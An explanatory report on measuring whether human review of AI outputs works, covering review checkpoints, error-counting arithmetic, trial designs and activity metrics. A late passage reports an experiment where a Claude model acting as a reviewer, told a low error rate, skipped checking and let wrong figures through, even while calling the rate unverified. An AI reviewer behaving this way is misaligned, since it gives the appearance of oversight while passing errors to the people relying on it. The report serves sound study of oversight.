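# Measuring whether human review of AI outputs works: comprehension, errors caught and the cost of repair

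## What a human review checkpoint does

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Hospitals do this with drafted messages to patients, software teams with generated code, and government agencies with recommended decisions on benefits. Review usually takes place at a review checkpoint, a point in a workflow where a person must approve, change or reject an AI output before anyone uses it. If an output goes out whether or not somebody has looked at it, staff have only an opportunity to review it, which is much weaker than a requirement.

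A human review checkpoint is meant to catch an AI system's mistakes. People who know the work can often spot them, but not always. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes research in which human involvement raises accuracy in some tasks, while in others people rely on the system so heavily that they miss its errors. An organisation therefore has to measure whether its own checkpoint works.

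### Three checkpoints

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large academic hospital in the Netherlands over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians were trying out GPT-4, a large language model, to draft replies to patients' online messages. They saw each patient's message with the draft, and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send the draft straight to the patient. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of the study's 919 replies.

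One of those replies was to a patient who had had norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks, named the test, and explained what might follow if the value came back high. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts in live pilots. Tim Burdick, a family physician, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that he doesn't foresee a portal answering patients without a clinician editing the reply first.

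A developer who reviews code has more to work with, because they can run it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, built a laboratory version of this checkpoint for 36 people who knew at least basic Python. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out a task on its own, wrote a function directly into the participant's file. The participant could read the requirements, inspect and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They also had to run a set of automated checks and get a pass before submitting the code. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but was still wrong, so a participant who relied on the checks alone would submit a defect.

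The third case is a caseworker who receives a recommended decision. In Nevada, people who dispute a ruling on their unemployment benefits get a hearing by video. Google software compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then gives an appeals referee a recommended decision, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The software can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and at least one referee reviews each recommendation, the head of the state's employment agency told Gizmodo in *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The referee checks the findings and the law, then either approves the decision or edits it and sends feedback for the agency to investigate, according to Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). State officials hoped to cut the time it takes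 to write a determination from several hours to five minutes in some cases. The launch was delayed because the tool wasn't accurate enough. By March 2026 the agency was rolling it out, at a total price of $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026).

In all three cases the reviewer could do the task without the AI, which is typical. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the role usually goes to experts in the subject or to oversight experts trained in how AI systems fail. The two groups know different things. For example, a nephrologist knows when a sentence about a kidney patient is wrong, but may know nothing about the kinds of mistakes a language model tends to make.

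Expertise helps only if the reviewer also has the material to judge the output and the power to change it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can exist in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to do it properly. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported a plan for a computer program to generate support plans for people in the national disability insurance scheme. Staff would have no discretion to amend them, so an official who read them would not be acting as a checkpoint, however carefully they read.

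More often, reviewers have the authority to reject an output, but using it takes extra effort. The UK Home Office has a tool that recommends which immigration action staff should consider next. It applies fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the checkpoint is much the same, because staff accept or reject each recommendation. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner, the UK's information-rights regulator, that it sets no targets for either answer (*Decision notice*, 2024). But the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents showing that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance (*Automating the hostile environment*). Accepting is therefore less work, which could sway an official with a backlog. This is an argument from the tool's design, and only data on officials' decisions could show how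 strong the effect is.

### When oversight counts as effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight from a 2025 research seminar on the subject. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the "likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" arising from the system.

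The last clause defines effectiveness by results, so neither the presence of a reviewer nor a log full of approvals proves that review is effective. The clause also has two parts, and a reviewer can satisfy one without the other. If a clinician corrects nine clumsy sentences in a week of drafts but overlooks one wrong dose, errors are less likely to reach patients, but the worst harm is as likely as before.

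Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues arrange from least to most demanding:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This requires enough awareness of the situation to take control safely.
- **Error detection.** A person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether this person can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.
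- **Synergy.** A person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone.

A review checkpoint serves mainly to detect errors. Synergy is a harder standard because the reviewer's own mistakes count against it. A reviewer who finds every error may still fall short of synergy by spoiling many sound outputs.

The checkpoint is only one layer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist reviews what the tool has marked on one patient's scan and corrects the report in real time. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance across many patients. The auditor and safety officers can see patterns that no single review would reveal, though usually too late to help the patient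 whose scan was reviewed.

Judging oversight by harm is difficult because harm is hard to observe. A wrong benefits decision may come to light months later on appeal, or never. Most measures of review therefore count errors, which an expert can recognise in a sample of outputs, and then estimate the harm those errors cause.

Error counts also leave out some of what people want from review. One purpose is accountability, which means that somebody has to answer for the decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, thinks policymakers are too quick to assume that a reviewer secures this, and warns them against confusing human presence with human judgement. Another purpose is to respect a person's right to be heard. A claimant in Nevada who has explained at a hearing why she left her job has an interest in a human weighing what she said,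 even if the software would have reached the same result. The stakes are higher because a district court there cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's (Fordham IPLJ). Some laws also require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. A checkpoint that catches very few errors might still be worth keeping for these reasons, but its defenders should then say so and not claim that it makes the outputs more accurate.

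### The four outcomes of a review

To count errors, we define an AI output as defective if an independent expert with full information would send it back. The reviewer's verdict can't be the standard because it is what we're testing. An edit doesn't prove the output was defective either. The clinician who changed three weeks to four may have corrected a mistake or may have preferred to be cautious, and we can't tell which from the text of the two replies.

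Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception. The reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong, gathers evidence, and acts once the evidence seems sufficient. Since the output is either defective or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it through, a review has four possible outcomes:

- An **error caught** is a defective output that the reviewer flags.
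- An **escaped error** is a defect that passes review and reaches use.
- A **sound output passed** is a good output that the reviewer leaves alone.
- A **false alarm** is a sound output that the reviewer flags as defective.

The four are linked through the reviewer's threshold for flagging an output. A reviewer who flags at the slightest doubt will catch more errors, but raise more false alarms, than one who flags only when certain. The number of errors caught is therefore a poor guide to skill on its own, because anyone can catch every error by sending back every output.

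A reviewer who flags a sound output may look again, find nothing wrong and leave it unchanged, which wastes only time. Or they may "correct" it into something false. This is a new error, a defect that the reviewer introduces by changing a sound output.

Reviewers may miss an error because they lack the relevant knowledge or because the screen doesn't show the fact that would reveal it. Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues describe people who defer to a recommendation when they could have sought out information and evaluated it themselves. One regular AI user they interviewed checked the system's work at first, then decided it was doing a good job and stopped. This is understandable. If the last two hundred outputs were fine, reading the next one carefully looks like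 wasted effort, and skipping the check does no visible damage until an output is bad.

Junggab Son, a computer scientist who examined the Nevada contract for The Nevada Independent, raised this worry about the referees, who could trust the AI's decision too much. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes a simulation that supports the general concern, in which all but one of the physicians "sent" at least one reply that contained an error. But a count of missed errors doesn't distinguish a doctor who skimmed the draft from one who read it closely without knowing the relevant drug interaction, and the two need different remedies.

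### An invented office

The running example is an invented office that reviews 10,000 AI drafts a month, of which 500 are defective. Its AI error rate, the share of outputs that are defective before any human review, is 5%.

Reviewers spend 3 minutes on each draft, or 500 hours a month in all. They flag 490 drafts, of which 300 are defective and 190 are sound. They repair all 300 defective drafts correctly but introduce errors into 95 of the sound ones. Reworking each flagged draft takes 10 minutes, which adds about 82 hours.

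| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defective drafts** | 300 errors caught | 200 escaped errors | 500 |
| **Sound drafts** | 190 false alarms, of which 95 become new errors | 9,310 sound outputs passed | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 490 | 9,510 | 10,000 |

So 200 errors escape and 95 are new, and 295 wrong drafts leave the office each month with a reviewer's approval.

A real office would have only the bottom row of this table. Its software would log the 490 drafts flagged and the 9,510 passed, along with the time reviewers took. Filling in the rows above requires knowing which drafts were defective, which is what the office needs reviewers to find out. A manager with only the log could truthfully report that staff had checked all 10,000 drafts at 3 minutes each and intervened in 4.9% of them, even if all 490 flags had been false alarms.

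To learn more, the office has to answer several separate questions. The log records how fast the review was. The office also needs to find out whether the reviewers understood the drafts they approved or just recognised a familiar layout and moved on, and how many of the 500 defective drafts they caught. Finally, it needs to know what the errors cost, both those that staff repaired and those that went out, and whether the final decisions were better than they would have been without review.

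## Comparing decisions with and without the review

A review checkpoint works only if the final decisions are better than they would have been without it. The invented office can't tell this from its log, which covers only reviewed work, so it needs something to compare that work with.

A task can be done by the AI alone, by a person who sees no AI output, or by the AI with a person reviewing its output. Comparing the reviewed output with the AI's output alone shows whether the review improves anything. Comparing it with the output of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is more accurate, shows whether it makes sense to combine them. Gaube and colleagues call this second standard synergy.

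Human review can improve an AI system's output and still give worse results than people would get without the AI. If the system writes poor replies, almost any competent reviewer will improve them, but the same staff might have written better ones themselves.

### Errors removed and errors added

Without review, all 500 of the office's defective drafts would go out. Reviewers repair 300 of them and introduce 95 new errors, which leaves:

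500 − 300 + 95 = 295 wrong drafts

The review therefore removes 205 errors a month, or 41% of the original 500, and the error rate falls from 5% to 2.95%. A manager who looked only at the errors caught would claim a 60% reduction. The difference is entirely due to errors that reviewers introduced.

The 41% figure compares the reviewed drafts with the AI alone. The office doesn't know how many of the 10,000 replies its staff would get wrong if they wrote them unaided. If they would get fewer than 295 wrong, staff alone would be more accurate than staff reviewing the AI's drafts, though they would probably need far more than 3 minutes a reply. The calculation also gives every error the same weight.

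How much the review helps depends on how good the AI is. These reviewers repair 60% of defective drafts and spoil 1% of sound ones (95 out of 9,500). If *e* is the AI error rate, then:

error rate after review = 0.4*e* + 0.01(1 − *e*)

Suppose the vendor improves the model until only 1% of drafts are defective, while the reviewers repair and spoil drafts at the same rates as before. Of the 100 defective drafts in every 10,000, they repair 60 and miss 40. They also spoil 99 of the 9,900 sound drafts, so the office sends out 139 wrong drafts, compared with 100 if there were no review. At these rates, the review adds more errors than it removes whenever the AI's error rate is below about 1.6%.

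Real reviewers might intervene less often once they have come to trust a system, or read its outputs less carefully. The office can't assume that last year's 41% still holds, so it should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human to the AI improved accuracy in one task and reduced it in another. Participants saw an AI prediction and then made the decision themselves. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% were the same in each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

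Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The experiment didn't directly test this explanation for the result, but it gives an organisation a reason to find out how well its reviewers do the task unaided before relying on their corrections.

### Designs for the comparison

The easiest comparison to make is between error rates in the months before and after review began. It is also the most likely to go wrong. If the vendor updated the model in the same month, or a seasonal rush brought in harder cases, the difference in error rates will reflect those changes as well as the effect of review.

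Comparing two versions of the same case is safer. The software saves each AI draft before the reviewer opens it, and then saves the version that goes out. Someone draws a random sample of cases, including ones that reviewers left unchanged, and removes anything that shows who wrote what. An expert later marks each version as defective or sound, without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided. This check, called a blind audit, could have settled whether the Dutch clinician was right to change three weeks to four.

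If the office could audit all 10,000 drafts perfectly, it would get this table:

| | Final version sound | Final version defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI draft defective** | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| **AI draft sound** | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 9,705 | 295 | 10,000 |

Only the 300 drafts that got better and the 95 that got worse show the review's effect. McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired results like these, uses just those drafts to calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be by chance. A real office would audit a sample, and the size it needs depends on how rare the errors are.

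The design mainly requires the expert's time, although the expert needs to read only one version wherever the reviewer changed nothing. It measures how the reviewers' changes affected the quality of the drafts, and assumes the office would otherwise have sent the AI drafts unaltered. It doesn't show what staff would have written on their own, or whether patients who got a corrected reply were better off.

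An organisation can measure the consequences of review by having software randomly send each finished AI draft either to a reviewer or out without review. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should differ only in whether anyone reviewed them. The organisation can then compare complaints, repeat enquiries, successful appeals and errors found in audits between the groups.

The drawback is that some people receive unreviewed work. If the office exempted 1,000 drafts from review, about 50 wrong ones would go out instead of about 30. An organisation might accept about 20 extra mistakes in summaries of internal meetings, but shouldn't accept them in advice on drug doses. Where unreviewed output is too dangerous to release, an organisation could randomise cases between the usual review and a stricter one, such as a second reader. That would measure what the stricter review adds, but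 wouldn't show whether the usual review achieves anything.

Another experiment has a person decide every case and randomises whether they see the AI output, to compare the human alone with the human plus AI. It suits courts and hospitals, where the law or ordinary caution may require a person to decide. The drawback is that staff must do some of the cases without the AI's help, which is slower.

On its own, this experiment tests whether the AI improves the human's decisions. Testing whether the human improves on the AI also requires the software to produce an output for every case, including those where staff don't see it, so that a blinded expert can score the AI's answers too. All three comparators then come from the same set of cases.

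### When nobody learns the right answer

An expert can tell whether a draft reply is wrong by reading it. But if a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A stricter reviewer can also appear to make fewer mistakes, because the bank sees every bad loan it made but none of the good loans it refused.

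Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how far randomisation can get around this. Their example is a court hearing soon after an arrest, where the judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or impose cash bail. The judge might mistakenly give a signature bond to somebody who then misses court or commits a crime, or impose cash bail on somebody who would have done neither on a signature bond. The court will usually learn of the first mistake, but it can't observe the second.

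Suppose that judges decide 1,000 cases without an algorithm's recommendation and 1,000 with it, and that chance determines which cases go in which group. The two groups should then contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows what that number is. But suppose that judges without the recommendation release 700 people who cause no trouble, and judges with it release 680. The other 20 must be among those who got cash bail. So the recommendation has led to 20 more unnecessary bail orders, although nobody can say how many there were in either group or who received them. In general:

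change in unnecessary bail orders = trouble-free releases without the recommendation − trouble-free releases with it

Now suppose that judges with the recommendation also release 10 fewer people who go on to offend. They have made 20 more unnecessary bail orders and 10 fewer mistaken releases, a net increase of 10 wrong decisions per 1,000. An analyst can also use the framework to weight the two mistakes differently, for instance if an unnecessary bail order seems half as bad as a crime that bail might have prevented.

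This works only if the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might change how they behave. The recommendation in one case must also not affect the judge's decision in the next. The researchers looked only at first arrests to make this more plausible. Under the framework, whether a decision was right depends only on what the person would do on a signature bond, not on what they would do under cash bail. Cash bail therefore counts as the right decision even for someone who would offend either way.

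Evaluating the algorithm alone is harder, because no group of defendants had their cases decided by it. The researchers know what it would have recommended in each case, but when it would have released someone on whom the judge imposed cash bail, they can't observe what that person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest differences in error that fit the data. This range is wider when the judge and the algorithm disagree more often.

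They applied the method to a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This algorithm scores a person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent one. It uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The analysis covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of them.

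The judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the recommendation was hidden and about 25% when it was visible. Seeing the recommendation therefore had some influence on the judge, but it didn't make the decisions detectably more accurate. Someone who measured only how often the judge and algorithm agreed might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

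The algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. For new violent crime, the judge alone made better decisions than the algorithm as long as an unnecessary bail order was treated as at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed offence. At lower weights, the data didn't show which was better. The researchers also asked Llama 3, a large language model, to decide the same cases from the same facts, and it was also harsher than the judge. In this court, the algorithm did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

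These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The assessment is also much simpler than a current AI system. The method generalizes more easily than the result, because researchers can use it to evaluate any system whose recommendation they can compute for each case.

### What the experiments have found

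The largest early comparison of people alone, AI alone and the two together was a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured all three. Because the experiments used different kinds of score, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

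The average combines two opposite results: the combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as at a review checkpoint. The 0.54 shortfall is therefore evidence that review can do harm outside an invented office, at least in tasks that the AI does better than the reviewer.

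The kind of task mattered too. On average, there were losses when the task was to choose between set options and a small gain when it was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments used older AI systems that made predictions or sorted things into categories, so the review is now partly out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss. This was a hint that the results were already changing.

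The loss also appears in newer studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with very little overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. That is a reason to try giving reviewers the parts they know best, but the studies differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory.

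The figure of 0.35 rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. The other experiments tested whether AI helped people but never measured the AI alone, so they can't show whether adding a person improved its results. The way the evidence was compiled is another weakness, because AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied so much between experiments in both meta-analyses that neither average can be used to predict what will happen at a particular checkpoint.

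*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured the accuracy of students alone, the model alone and the two together. In it, 68 medical students in Germany diagnosed three written cases. Half could use search engines and reference sites but no language model. The other half answered under the same conditions, then consulted ChatGPT-4o and answered again. Students with the model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for the model alone. Their lead over the model alone was only 6 answers out of 102.

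The same trial shows the risk of relying on a single comparison. One case described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and the model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood. Students with the model and students without it had similar accuracy, at 52.9% and 55.9%. But 73.5% of the students who used the model had been right before they consulted it. Only one of them had started with the wrong childhood diagnosis, and more than a third ended with it. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the disease and kept their correct answer. Without the students' first answers, Roemer and colleagues could not have seen how many correct diagnoses the model's advice had displaced.

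The most encouraging result comes from a trial with practising doctors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 patients referred to a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient. One, chosen at random, could read an assessment by AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ask AMIE questions in a chat. A subspecialist then judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had AMIE's help.

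The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 14 of the assisted assessments (13.1%) and 26 of the unassisted ones (24.3%). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The subspecialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They worked at the institution where the team had developed AMIE's instructions, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. None of the assessments affected a patient's care.

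This is good evidence that the AI helped the cardiologists, and it fits both meta-analyses, which also found that people do better with AI than without. But the trial had no group in which AMIE worked alone, so it can't show whether the cardiologists improved on AMIE's assessments or made them worse. The second possibility is a real concern. In a 2024 trial that O’Sullivan and colleagues cite, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it on six written cases, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

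The cardiologists also reported how often AMIE made things up. They noticed no hallucinations in 91.6% of cases and probably clinically significant ones in 6.5%. Some involved scan findings that weren't in the patient's reports, and when a cardiologist challenged one of these, AMIE withdrew it. The percentages reflect only the hallucinations that cardiologists noticed. If a cardiologist believed an invented finding, the case was recorded as having no hallucination. The figures therefore can't establish that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, which is what O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude.

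## Completion speed, approval rates and other activity measures

Organisations count completion time, throughput, approvals, overrides and time on screen because these figures are easy to get. Review software already records when a reviewer opened a draft, when they decided and what they decided, so a manager can see each day's figures the next morning with almost no extra work. Comparing decisions with and without review takes experts' time, and the results may not arrive for months. These activity measures record what reviewers did but not whether they were right.

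OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on staff productivity and on how often people intervene in the work of AI agents (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). None of these figures measures whether staff understand the work.

The invented office can calculate all of the following from its log:

| Measure | How to calculate it | The office's figure | What it can show |
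|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | time spent ÷ drafts reviewed | 3 minutes, or 3.5 with rework | What review costs in staff time |
| Throughput | drafts reviewed ÷ hours spent | 20 an hour, or 17 with rework | Whether staff can keep up with incoming drafts |
| Approval rate | drafts passed unchanged ÷ drafts reviewed | 95.1% | Whether reviewers ever send anything back |
| Override rate | drafts changed or rejected ÷ all drafts | 4.9% | The highest possible catch rate, if the office knows the AI error rate |
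| Time on screen | time of decision − time of opening | 3 minutes on average | Which drafts a reviewer can't have read in full |

Some of the five rows repeat the same information. Throughput is the inverse of completion time, and because the office reviews every draft, the approval rate is 100% minus the override rate.

### Time on screen

Time on screen can show that a reviewer approved a letter too quickly to have read it all, but it can't show that they checked it carefully. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word letter takes 96 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves it after 20 seconds would have had to read at 1,200 words a minute, so we can be confident they didn't read it all. A reviewer who approves it after three minutes may have checked every fact against the patient's record, or may have left the letter open while answering the phone.

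Approving a letter in 20 seconds doesn't always mean the reviewer neglected it. The reviewer might have read it earlier in another window, or it might be a standard letter in which only two sentences ever change. But if one reviewer approves hundreds of letters that quickly, a manager has good reason to ask how the reviewer is checking them.

The share of approvals that took less than the minimum reading time is a better measure than average review time. The software can work out that minimum from the length of each draft. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on half the drafts and 5 minutes 40 seconds on the other half, the average is 3 minutes, even though nobody has properly read half the drafts. The share of too-fast approvals will stop being a useful measure if reviewers learn that a timer is running and leave drafts open while they do something else.

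### The override rate

Suppose the office's manager learns from an outside audit that 5% of the AI's drafts are defective, and the log shows an override rate of 4.9%. The manager can't conclude from these similar rates that reviewers are changing the defective drafts, because many of the overrides could be of drafts that had nothing wrong with them.

In fact, 40% of the defective drafts still went out. The two percentages are close because the 190 false alarms nearly make up for the 200 misses. In general:

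override rate = catch rate × AI error rate + false alarm rate × (1 − AI error rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that reviewers flag, here 190 out of 9,500, or 2%. The office's override rate is therefore 0.6 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 4.9%. But the manager knows only the override rate and the AI error rate, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The override rate would also be 4.9% if reviewers caught 490 errors and raised no false alarms, or if they caught no errors and flagged 490 sound drafts.

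Trends in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If a new model cut the AI error rate to 1% and reviewers worked exactly as before, the override rate would fall to about 2.6%. It would fall by about the same amount if the AI stayed the same and the catch rate dropped from 60% to 14%. A manager who expected the new model to be better would probably attribute the fall to the model in either case.

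The override rate is still useful when it is low. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of drafts they flag, so:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ AI error rate

If the office's override rate were 1%, its reviewers would be catching at most 20% of errors, and the manager would know this without auditing any reviewed drafts. At 4.9%, the ceiling is 98%, so the manager can rule out almost no possible catch rate.

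Setting a target for the override rate would make things worse. A reviewer who knew the target was 5% could meet it by flagging one draft in twenty at random, which would catch about 25 of the 500 errors.

### How errors caught depend on checking time

Completion speed can mislead because reviewers can finish quickly by skipping the checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. Judged by completion time alone, the second analyst saved more time, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures later.

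Lijo, an independent researcher, uses a simple model to connect the time spent checking with the errors found. Suppose that a draft contains one defect and that a reviewer who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to spot it at any moment. If the defect takes *k* minutes to find on average, the chance of spotting it in the next short interval d*V* is d*V*/*k*. Let *u* be the chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it after *V* minutes. Then:

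d*u*/d*V* = −*u*/*k*, which gives *u* = exp(−*V*/*k*)

chance of finding the defect in *V* minutes = 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

The office's reviewers catch 60% of errors in 3 minutes. Solving 1 − exp(−3/*k*) = 0.6 gives *k* = 3 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 3.3 minutes. The model then gives these figures for other checking times:

| Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors a month | Reading hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
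| 1 | 26% | 368 | 167 |
| 2 | 46% | 271 | 333 |
| 3 | 60% | 200 | 500 |
| 4 | 71% | 147 | 667 |
| 6 | 84% | 80 | 1,000 |

If reviewers cut their time per draft from 3 minutes to 1, they would read 60 drafts an hour instead of 20 and let through 168 more errors a month. The override rate would also fall, as long as false alarms didn't increase. A manager with only the log would see faster staff and fewer corrections, and could easily conclude that the AI had improved.

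These figures rest on a single known point, so the office can't tell from them whether the curve has the right shape. Suppose reviewers lack the knowledge to recognise 40% of the errors and spot the rest almost immediately. They would also catch 60% in 3 minutes, but they would catch just as many in 2 minutes or in 30. To find out which is true, the office would have to measure the catch rate at two or more checking times. The model also leaves out false alarms and new errors.

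### Overrating the AI

Lijo goes on to ask how long a reviewer should check. Let *q* be the AI error rate, *R* the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes that an escaped error costs somebody later. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total should check for:

*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

If the AI error rate is below *q*₀, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, checking an output takes 5 minutes (*k*), a repair takes 10 minutes and an uncaught error takes up 10 hours, so *q*₀ is about 0.85%.

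When the AI error rate *q* is above *q*₀, the share of drafts that go out wrong, *q* × exp(−*V*/*k*), always equals *q*₀. So if the AI improves, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking and lets through just as many errors as before. The work gets faster but no more accurate until the AI is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile at all. This is a precise version of the worry that reviewers will read less carefully as a system gets better, though here they do so rationally.

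Now suppose 3 minutes is the right checking time for the office's 5% error rate, but the reviewer thinks the AI is better than it is. Under the model, a reviewer who believed the rate was 2.7% would check for only 1 minute, and 368 errors would escape instead of 200. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of 1.84 multiplies the escaped errors by the same factor, but the only difference recorded in the log is that this reviewer is three times as fast.

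Trusting the AI too much also loses more time than trusting it too little. With Lijo's example figures, and an AI that is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who overrates it tenfold appears to save 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Underrating it tenfold loses 7 minutes. The exact numbers depend on the assumed curve, but under any curve, a reviewer who overrates the AI and minimises expected time will check no longer than a well-informed one and catch no more errors.

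Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. A Claude model checked briefs containing nine financial figures, some with one figure that Lijo had deliberately made wrong. It could look up lines in the company accounts, and it was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and that each error it missed would lose 10 hours. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true rate, but when it was told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

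Warning the AI reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. It also tended to check either everything or nothing, whereas in the model checking time rises gradually with the error rate. The results are a reason for organisations to be careful about what they tell AI reviewers, but not evidence of how a tired caseworker would behave.

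Some evidence from people fits the same pattern. Lijo re-analyses an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have reasonably checked less because they knew nothing serious depended on the answer. Lijo accepts that the published data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

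### Perceived and measured speed

These figures need care even as measures of speed, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 experienced developers, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and for nearly all of the tasks a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

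Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, according to the times they recorded for each one. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought the cut had been 20%.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip because the number of lines written or changes completed can rise even if no more work gets done. AI can make code longer without making it do more, and developers can split one job into several smaller ones.

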